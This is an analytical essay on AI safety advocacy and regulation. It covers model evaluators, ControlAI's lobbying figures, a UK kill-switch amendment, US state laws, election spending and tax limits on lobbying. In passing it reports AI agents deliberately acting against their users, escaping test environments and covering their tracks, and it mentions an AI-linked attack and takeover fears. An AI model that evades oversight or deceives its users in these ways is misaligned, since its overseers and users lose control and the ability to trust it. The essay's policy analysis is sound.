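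GenericModel knew that AI would need a much faster version of the process, and was very sympathetic to a pause but doubted that anyone would pass one. So the two men's real disagreement may be about politics. Campaigners who think a legislature would now accept a strict law have little reason to settle for compulsory testing, while those who think it would refuse may see testing as the best first step available.

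### Do evaluators reassure officials?

Before the Hugging Face attack, Alfour counted mentions of extinction on evaluators' websites and found few. Some of the evaluators' staff have since spoken more bluntly. Cotra wrote on her personal blog that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that there might not be another warning before it was too late. Hobbhahn told senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots".

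Alfour could point out that Cotra wrote this on her own blog, not in METR's report, and that the witness who centred his testimony on the race to superintelligence was Kokotajlo, whose organisation is not an evaluator. Still, a senator who listened to Hobbhahn probably did not conclude that the situation was under control.

Mild test results can reassure people even when evaluators speak plainly. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A long series of tests in which models do nothing terrible could have the same effect on officials. Alfour doesn't name any official who was reassured by a test result, but few officials would say so publicly.

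Worrying results don't always alarm people either. In May 2026 METR published a report on AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to make developers adopt safety frameworks followed in June, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of it doesn't connect it to the report. After the attack, Branch (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that when researchers described dangers, policymakers had frequently treated them as future concerns.

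The attack had a named victim and prompted two bills within days. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* made a similar point about letters sent in August, in which lawmakers used the incidents as a vivid example to push for federal standards. Evaluators can investigate a disaster after it happens, but they would prefer to get attention before one.

### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

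In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems have done. But a legislator who wants to delay binding rules can use the same idea to argue that there isn't enough evidence yet.

In 2024 several members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. Newsom later vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues set a passage from the letter beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 article against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance shows that industries facing regulation have used requests for more evidence to delay needed rules, though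 it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong about AI.

Evidence about AI is also skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, and no experiment can show how often superintelligence leads to disaster. Even narrower questions can take a long time to answer, as Anthropic found with biological attacks. A legislature that had insisted on an answer before acting would still have been waiting.

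Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, because rules about registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

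Representative Suhas Subramanyam believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but said he couldn't know, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. With a reporting law, he could learn how common they are, and Congress could then decide whether to legislate further.

Without such rules, companies may have a reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against documenting dangers, because the records could hurt them in court. If the law requires a risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by having no record. Courts and the public can also compare its record with those of other developers.

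The paper lists 15 such rules, including compulsory assessments by independent third parties, so it doesn't support closing the evaluators down. But its survey of seven jurisdictions in February 2025 gives some reason to doubt that testing naturally leads to law. The UK and the United States each fully met only the goal of setting up a government institute to study AI risks and evaluate models, while the EU met nine of the 15 goals.

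This looks like a small example of what Alfour worries about, since two governments were testing models while requiring almost nothing of the companies. It can't show that testing replaced rules, because both institutes were little more than a year old and many governments without one had no rules either. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws covering several of the other goals, which suggests that the institutes at least didn't prevent such laws.

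Opponents say that process rules burden companies and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the biggest developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Campaigners for a ban could object, conversely, that persuading policymakers this way might take too long. Alfour also rejects the premise that a strict rule should wait for better evidence.

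### Campaigners disagree about tests

PauseAI wants compulsory evaluations that would trigger a halt if a model could copy itself to other machines or build more powerful AI. It argues that governments would take an important step towards a global treaty if they adopted the same tests and red lines. For self-replication, its plan points to a test written by UK AISI, an organisation whose work Alfour thinks should perhaps stop.

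Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who thinks no scientific result can replace advocacy, has said she sees no safety benefit in building another such test. Someone replied that evaluations also help experts track what AI can do. Another participant in the discussion, more pessimistic than Elmore, said evaluations don't convince policymakers at all.

That is no longer a fair description of Washington, where a senator based much of an investigation on evaluators' findings. Elmore's narrower claim has held up better. The findings didn't establish whether Congress should choose liability, audits, a new investigating agency or a ban, and people with a view on that question had to argue for it.

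ControlAI now rarely cites evaluators because, Alfour explains, leading experts' joint warning about extinction is more useful to the group than technical results without context. This preference fits the group's aim, since a lawmaker who already accepts that superintelligence could kill everyone doesn't need to know what the latest model scored on a hacking test. PauseAI, however, needs such scores to tell governments when to stop.

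Neither Alfour nor his critics cite a survey experiment on whether test results change anyone's mind about regulation. A researcher could run one by randomly assigning legislators' staff to read a summary of METR's findings, the experts' warning about extinction, both, or neither, and asking which laws they would support. If adding the findings to the warning did not increase support for binding rules, campaigners would have little reason to spend their limited time with lawmakers on test results.

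## What has money spent on campaigning for binding rules achieved?

Alfour wants donors to move their money from evaluations to campaigns. Whether that is good advice depends on how well the campaigns work. ControlAI, the group he advises, has published detailed figures on its own results, and two of its allies have compared it with older British campaigns. In the United States, campaigners have helped pass state laws, though weaker ones than they first wanted, and some have started spending on elections.

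### What ControlAI's signatures are worth

lgonza and a co-author published their study of ControlAI's work with British politicians in 2026. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. They took much of their data from ControlAI and let the group comment on a draft. They disclose these ties and invite criticism.

ControlAI began writing to British politicians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees in this period, and about three of them worked on briefing British parliamentarians.

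About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters signed afterwards. The rate is high, but it covers only politicians who agreed to meet a group that campaigns about extinction, and they were probably more open to the idea than colleagues who ignored the email. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78, so roughly 47 of the 125 signatories must have signed in some other way, such as by replying to an email. The study attributes five to ten signatures to messages from constituents.

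The statement is also milder than ControlAI's own aim, as it does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction treated as a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It then asks Britain to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what the party already said it would. The study rates signing as a "High" level of commitment, which looks generous.

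When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to the study. ControlAI's results in Canada suggest that its method doesn't depend on unusual talent or connections. A single employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers there in about half a year, and the Canadian Parliament held several hearings on the risks of AI.

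ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, reported in March 2026 that the group had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers across all countries (Andrea, 2026). Its pace in Washington is less clear because sources disagree about the period. ControlAI's budget plan says about one employee met 18 members of Congress in five months, or 3.6 a month, while lgonza's study says reaching the same 18 took about nine months, or about 2 a month.

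### Is ControlAI more efficient than other campaigns?

The study compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns chosen for their variety. All eight were well known and fairly successful, which makes the comparison harder for ControlAI. The study concludes that ControlAI ranks at or near the top for how quickly it recruited parliamentarians, and that it did so with fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

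Two of the eight campaigns are not much help for comparison, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign (PSC) signed up 1,152 local councillors through an online form. For the other six, the study gives enough figures to calculate how many politicians each campaign signed up per year for every full-time person doing parliamentary work. ControlAI signed up 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year, which is about 31 for each of the three people doing this work.

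| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Time | Parliamentary staff (FTE) | Recruits per FTE per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
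| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on global poverty | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI's 31 falls within Zero Hour's range, so ControlAI was not clearly more efficient. Zero Hour did better than ControlAI if it had one person on parliamentary work, and worse if it had two. The comparison also favours new campaigns. The most sympathetic politicians tend to sign early and the number of MPs is limited, so a campaign's average falls over time. It would be fairer to compare the first sixteen months of each campaign.

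Counting only parliamentary staff favours Zero Hour, however, because it relied on constituents to press their MPs and had 75,523 registered supporters to do this. When all staff are counted, ControlAI recruited 6 to 10 politicians per person per year, Zero Hour about 3, and the People's Pledge 15 to 22. But many of Zero Hour's 15 people were volunteers, and some of ControlAI's employees worked on other countries.

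The study appears to overstate ControlAI's reach, which it puts at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with 6.8% of councillors for the PSC. The 8.9% figure implies that the 125 signatories came from a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster, but 32 of the 125 sit elsewhere. Counting only the 93 Westminster signatories lowers the share to about 6.6%, slightly below the PSC's.

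Signatures are only a means to a law, and some older campaigns are well ahead of ControlAI in getting one. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the EU, which the authors call a much bigger success than anything ControlAI has achieved. ControlAI had a harder start than either campaign, since most politicians already knew about climate change and the European Union, but few had heard of superintelligence.

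The campaign also had stronger opposition. The authors counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI. They admit that the two groups have different targets, since the industry concentrates on ministers and ControlAI on ordinary members of Parliament. But ministers write most British laws, so the campaign appears to be weakest in its access to ministers.

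The authors conclude that more money for ControlAI is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways of reducing the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Their comparison doesn't show this, because they count staff rather than spending and compare ControlAI only with other campaigns.

### What happened to the kill switch

ControlAI's supporters have tried to amend one bill. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly called the amendment an AI "kill switch". ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

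Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of the amendment, which would have allowed the government to create a power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and a company could have challenged enforcement action in the High Court.

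NC12 would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence. The emergency had to involve an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a model that escaped control during training would apparently not have counted. The amendment mentioned superintelligent AI only in a list of dangers that the government would have had to report on every six months. For a group that wants a ban, this was a small first step, although Parliament would have recognised the danger in law.

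The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. MPs voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), including one on digital sovereignty, which they rejected by 255 votes to 77, and one on a register of hostile foreign powers. The third was on sharing data with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026). So NC12 apparently never went to a vote.

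The idea came back in September, after the Hugging Face attack. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers such as a kill switch. A few days later the government rejected the kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, Slashdot, 2026, relaying a BBC report).

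The government returned to the issue on 12 October, when it said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the clause went much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith opposes the clause, partly because regulation might delay British access to the best models, so she had reason to stress how broad it was.

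If she is right, the government rejected ControlAI's amendment and then asked for powers over AI companies in the same bill. ControlAI may deserve some credit, because its supporters had been raising the subject since March. But the October announcement also mentioned work by UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on incidents involving autonomous agents, which suggests that the Hugging Face attack mattered at least as much. Another campaign group, PauseAI UK (2026), told Parliament that it had helped organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and coordinated a letter signed by more than 60 politicians. If campaigners did help bring about the clause, they helped create a power to require tests, which would give evaluators more work.

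### A 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year

ControlAI thinks it could achieve far more with a larger budget. Its plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that $50 million a year would give the group about a 10% chance of bringing about an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%. The plan describes the $50 million as a very rough figure that could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

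The money would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, enough to meet all of them within three to six months, and about six more to work with state legislators. ControlAI would also match its current British effort in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions. It would spend about $16 million on advertising, because it believes people must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. The American share would reach each adult only about three times if spread evenly, or about 30 times if aimed at a tenth of adults.

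ControlAI would use the advertising to find supporters who will write to politicians. It hopes to increase its mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year. About 2% of subscribers now contact a lawmaker when the group asks, so at that rate one request to 2 million people would produce about 40,000 messages. If people on the larger list were less committed and the rate fell to 0.5%, one request would still produce about 10,000.

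Other American campaigns on major issues have cost much more. The plan cites roughly $400 million for abortion campaigns in 2024 and $220 million for Proposition 22, the California ballot measure on gig workers. Miotti and his co-authors think they can manage with less because almost nobody wants to die, so a campaign against extinction should meet less resistance than one that divides voters. That seems right about voters, but less so about the companies that would have to stop their most valuable work. ControlAI also expects a ban to slow improvements in general-purpose AI and make countries give up some economic and military advantages, and people with a lot to lose may persuade themselves that the risk is small.

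The plan's critics objected mostly to the estimated 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year. In a footnote, the authors said they produced the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". One commenter said they gave no reason why the chance with $500 million should be 30% and not 3% or 0.003%. Another wanted to see a record of past forecasts before trusting this one. Others replied that people in this community routinely state their gut feelings as percentages, and that skill at forecasting may have little to do with skill at running a campaign. ControlAI changed the title of the post, which had originally promised the 10% chance.

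One of the authors said that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. He had started by estimating the chance of passing each major barrier, but stopped because this method tends to give a lower answer whenever somebody thinks of another barrier.

The footnote lists six barriers. ControlAI must keep a healthy culture while growing very fast, its estimates of what advertising can buy must hold, and it must prove its approach at the larger scale and keep raising money. AI must then become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments must understand the danger well enough to act effectively. The major powers must agree to a ban, or a coalition must be strong enough to deter the countries that refuse. If the six steps are equally likely, the guess of a 10% overall chance requires each to have about a 68% chance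 of success once the earlier ones have succeeded (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). If each had an even chance, the overall chance would be below 2%. A 68% chance is easy to believe for the advertising estimates but much harder for an agreement between the United States and China.

The authors' figures also imply that each extra dollar does less good as the budget grows. The first $50 million a year buys ten percentage points, at $5 million per point, and the next $450 million buys twenty, at $22.5 million per point. Miotti, however, expected later employees to do at least as well as the first ones at getting meetings, because each new supporter makes the next lawmaker easier to approach. Both could be true if a campaign gains momentum at first and later runs out of receptive politicians.

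### From SB 1047 to the laws that passed

American campaigners have more laws to show for their work. Their most ambitious attempt was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, formally sponsored it. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

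The campaign got SB 1047 through both houses of the legislature despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and in 2025 Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which drew on their report. Encode sponsored this bill as well, and Newsom signed it. SB 53 kept the duties to publish safety plans and report safety incidents but dropped the audits and the ban on releasing models that carried an unreasonable risk.

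New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, agreed to amendments. These brought the law close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

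Campaigners helped win two disclosure laws but lost the strongest parts of both original bills. It is unclear how much credit they deserve, because Wiener and Bores were already interested in the subject and might have proposed legislation without them. But a sponsor in California helps draft a bill, finds witnesses and organises support, and no evaluator played that role. The state laws are better evidence that advocacy gets laws passed than ControlAI's signatures are.

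### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

A weak rule is one a company can obey without changing what it builds or releases. SB 53 is mostly weak in this sense, because a developer can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. A strong rule can make a company give up something it wants. The bans on unreasonably risky releases would have done this, and a ban on superintelligence would do it to a much greater degree. Campaigners disagree about whether winning weak rules makes strong ones more likely.

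Miotti and his co-authors think that people who only vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures, unfocused policies that leave superintelligence legal, and that only an understanding of extinction risk can keep governments from doing the same. They cite the environmental movement as a warning. It made the environment a prominent issue but, in their view, failed to reduce emissions because it lacked focus and opposed helpful technologies such as nuclear power. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes and has since dropped every subject except extinction. Yet NC12, its most advanced attempt at legislation, was itself a half-measure because it left superintelligence legal.

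New York gives some support to the fear that weak laws get in the way of stronger ones. California had already passed its weak law, SB 53, when Governor Hochul negotiated over the RAISE Act, and she could use it as a model for a weaker version. Without SB 53, she might have signed something stronger, but she might also have vetoed the bill, as Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in California. The U.S. Senate draft of September 2026 would offer a duty of care in exchange for overriding state laws, so a weak national law could remove stronger state ones.

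Illinois, by contrast, has made the rules slightly stronger. Its legislature could build on laws already signed in California and New York. It copied much of their text and added compulsory audits, which SB 1047 had included but California had dropped. The change is small because the audits check only whether a company follows its own framework.

British climate policy, which supplied several of the comparisons for ControlAI, is a longer test. The Climate Change Act of 2008 required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised this to net zero. Zero Hour then began campaigning for a still stricter law, with the support of 246 parliamentarians, so the first law didn't end demand for more. But Parliament has not passed Zero Hour's bill. The 2008 Act also set a binding target from the start, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents, so the example is better evidence that a strong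 law can be strengthened than that a weak one can.

Eleven years also passed between the two climate targets, but some witnesses at Hawley's hearing expected AI companies to automate their own research within two or three years.

### Money in elections

Some donors have tried to change who makes the laws. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target, partly because of the RAISE Act.

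Public First Action, the bipartisan group that received $20 million from Anthropic, is on the other side and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its founders are two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. Even with Anthropic's gift, it started with about a fifth of what its opponents had been promised. Anthropic would itself have to obey the rules the group wants, and critics suspect that established companies favour regulation that smaller rivals would struggle to comply with.

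Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, but the result is weak evidence of which group spent its money better. Both groups have supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Judging the spending would require comparing districts where a group advertised with similar districts where it didn't, and then checking how the winners voted on AI.

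A group can also influence legislators without defeating a candidate. If an assembly member in another state sees an industry group spend millions against Bores, she may decide not to sponsor a safety bill, an effect that would not be visible in election results. A safety group with enough money might reassure her that somebody will defend her. That may be the best argument for Public First Action, but the effect would be very hard to measure.

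### What research on lobbying and protest shows

Political scientists have tested some of these methods in experiments. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan 2009) studied a real campaign for a smoking ban in New Hampshire, in which supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators but not the others. The emails raised support for the ban by about 12 percentage points. ControlAI's supporters use the same method, but on a much less familiar subject, and legislators' inboxes are fuller now.

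Professional lobbying has done less well. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reported four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found an effect on legislators. These results are a reason for some caution about ControlAI's 48.5%, which has no comparison group of similar politicians who were never briefed. But lobbyists usually talk to legislators who already have a position on the issue. ControlAI says that most of the politicians it meets have never heard the case before, and a first conversation may have more effect than later ones.

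Advertising is a weak point in both ControlAI's plan and election spending. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Party loyalty explains much of this. Few voters' views on superintelligence follow party lines, so advertisements might change more minds about AI than about candidates. That advantage would shrink if the parties took opposite sides.

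The research on protest is more encouraging. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott (2013) studied the Tea Party rallies of April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, so they could compare otherwise similar areas with larger and smaller protests. The areas with good weather later cast more Republican votes, and their representatives voted more conservatively. PauseAI could hope for a similar effect, but AI protests have been tiny compared with the Tea Party's, which brought out hundreds of thousands of people on one day, and the Tea Party also had a major party to join.

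### Can campaigning make things worse?

A campaign can do more harm than good if one party adopts it and the other then opposes it. A campaign that relies on one party also loses support when that party loses seats. In the British study, the Conservative Environment Network had recruited more than 130 Conservative MPs, but only 49 were left after the party lost the 2024 election. ControlAI has avoided these problems so far by recruiting from all sides. NC12's supporters included John McDonnell from the left of Labour and Sir Desmond Swayne from the right of the Conservatives. That will be harder to repeat in Washington, where the bills to ban superintelligence came from Sanders and Casar, both on the left, and President Trump opposes restrictions on the industry. Hawley's investigation shows some Republican interest, but only from one senator.

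Protest can also make the public hostile. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports a series of experiments in which extreme tactics such as blocking roads attracted attention but reduced support for the movement. Radical groups don't always hurt their cause, though. Support for the moderate Friends of the Earth rose after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London, according to *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024). An unpopular protest against AI might similarly make ControlAI's briefings look reasonable, but it might also lead a politician who cannot tell the groups apart to cancel a meeting with ControlAI.

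A campaign's success can attract richer opponents. Leading the Future appeared after SB 1047 had nearly become law, and it attacked the author of the RAISE Act. Campaigners can answer that companies with so much at stake would have spent the money eventually, and that legislators are better off with some organised support when that happens. They are probably right about the industry's spending in general, but the timing still matters. If a campaign alarms the industry with a bill it cannot pass, it may face a better-funded opponent when it returns with a bill it could otherwise have passed.

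A commenter on ControlAI's plan raised the more basic worry that governments might race to get superintelligence first if campaigners convince them it could be decisive. Earlier warnings about powerful AI had helped to inspire the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to build it themselves. The commenter thought that only a mass movement able to overrule politicians could prevent a race between governments.

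A co-author of the plan replied that Sam Altman was an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei a researcher, so each carried on with his profession. The co-author added that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution once those people understand the danger. The critic answered that a politician's profession is to seek power. Another commenter said that politics had done fairly well at limiting nuclear weapons, and was told that politics had also created them.

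The worry that campaigning will encourage governments to build superintelligence is strongest when officials hear only that it would be powerful. If they also believe that nobody could control it, they have a reason to stop everyone from building it, including their own side. ControlAI therefore insists on talking about extinction as well as power. Its statement to British politicians says that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, which supports stopping everyone. But a defence ministry that believed its own engineers could control such systems might take the same statement as a reason to build them.

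## Why have funders and organisations not moved more money to campaigning?

Most big AI safety donors still prefer research to campaigning, even though campaigners have helped to pass laws. US tax law explains some of this preference. The rest depends on which policies and campaigners funders trust, and whether enough people can do the work.

### What US law allows

Most AI safety research groups in the United States are 501(c)(3) charities, and the law limits how much they can lobby. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), these charities may not campaign in elections at all, while 501(c)(4)s can lobby freely and may campaign in elections as long as that isn't their main activity.

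A charity can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to judge its lobbying by an "expenditure test", which sets a limit according to its budget. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula. A charity that spends $10 million a year on its mission may spend $225,000 on lobbying, plus 5% of its budget above $1.5 million:

$225,000 + 0.05 × ($10,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $650,000

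The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, so if this one spent $850,000 on lobbying, it would owe $50,000. If it lobbies too much over a four-year period, it may lose its tax exemption. Section 4911 of the tax code also limits spending on appeals for the public to press legislators to a quarter of the overall lobbying limit, or $162,500 here. That could be a problem for a charity that wanted to copy ControlAI's letter-writing campaigns.

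By the same formula, a charity with METR's reported 2025 budget of $8.2 million could spend about $560,000 a year on lobbying without changing its tax status. That is more than the $310,000 the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* says that a foundation owes a penalty tax if it spends money on lobbying or influencing a particular election. The IRS makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research.

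But a foundation can support a charity that lobbies on AI, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it tries to influence state laws on mental health. The foundation owes no tax on a general grant, even if the charity later uses the money for that work.

A grant to a 501(c)(4) is harder because the foundation must take "expenditure responsibility". The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes this as making all reasonable efforts to see that the group spends the grant only on its stated purpose, and getting full reports. That purpose can't be lobbying, so a foundation could pay a 501(c)(4) to study AI accidents but not to lobby senators for a bill.

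The rules also affect individuals who keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Tristan Williams, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), estimates that 501(c)(4)s often can't get money from such funds, foundations or company matching schemes, which together make up about 38% of US giving. Some charities pass money on to 501(c)(4)s but may be unable to handle large sums. When CAIP was raising money in 2025, one of them, Manifund, was willing to commit at least $50,000 but wasn't sure it could handle $400,000.

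Legal limits constrain campaigning, but they are rarely the first obstacle. PauseAI US and MIRI both campaign as charities. If tax status were the main problem, advocacy charities would have much less trouble raising money than 501(c)(4)s, yet a commenter quoted earlier said nearly all the advocacy charities he had in mind were short of money.

None of this applies to UK AISI, because British ministers, not donors, decide where its public money goes.

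### What the tax deduction is worth

Gifts to 501(c)(4)s generally aren't tax-deductible (IRS, *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*). The 2026 forum essay urging donors to fund lobbying groups calculates the effect for a donor who has an income of $5 million and is considering giving $1 million to a charity.

*Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Kraschel and York, 2025) describes the rules used in the example, which took effect in 2026. Donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and those in the top tax bracket save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted.

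| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gift to the charity | $1,000,000 |
| Part she can't deduct (0.5% of $5 million) | $25,000 |
| Part she can deduct | $975,000 |
| Federal tax saved (35%) | $341,250 |
| What the gift costs her | $658,750 |

She could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group at the same cost to herself. The charity would get about 1.5 times as much money, so she should choose the lobbying group only if a dollar does at least 1.5 times as much good there. State tax deductions can raise that threshold.

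For smaller gifts, the tax advantage of giving to a charity rather than a lobbying group can disappear. Donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, so an engineer with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 in a year can't deduct any of it.

A donor who thinks lobbying is only slightly better than research therefore has a good reason to keep funding charities. But Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, has suggested that a good advocate may be worth ten good researchers, and a factor of 1.5 would hardly deter a donor who agreed with him. The deduction also favours charities that campaign, such as PauseAI US, over 501(c)(4)s, so it gives donors no reason to prefer METR to PauseAI US.

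### The reasons funders give

Funders seldom explain a refusal in public, partly because criticism can hurt the group they turned down, and much of what outsiders know about the refusals comes from people who wanted the money. A commenter under the forum essay said that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy often write about their grants, though in less detail than he would like.

Coefficient Giving has explained its early caution. In 2021 one of its staff, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that people disagreed about how to respond to advanced AI, and even about whether speeding up its development was good or bad. Given that disagreement, a funder in 2021 had an obvious reason to pay for research first, since a campaign for the wrong law could do harm. By 2023 Muehlhauser tentatively thought that some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome.

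Coefficient Giving has since funded some advocacy. According to *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors*, it made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation for both charitable and 501(c)(4) work. The forum essay suggests that Coefficient Giving avoids politically charged work for fear of damaging its reputation, and that it was willing to fund this group because the group works with both parties. This is a guess by someone who wants more money for lobbying, and the funder may have had other reasons.

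The fear that AI safety will become a partisan issue has some basis. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. One commenter on Green-Lowe's posts thought that working with the Biden administration had been enough to turn Republicans against AI safety. Green-Lowe thought the damage was smaller, because the Republican staffers he met in 2025 seemed to be waiting for the White House to take a position. He advises campaigners to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

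Funders' caution about party politics can also leave a campaign with fewer allies. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, wrote in January 2025 that Coefficient Giving had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. If other funders did the same, the remaining AI policy groups would look more Democratic, and later donors would have more reason to worry about seeming partisan.

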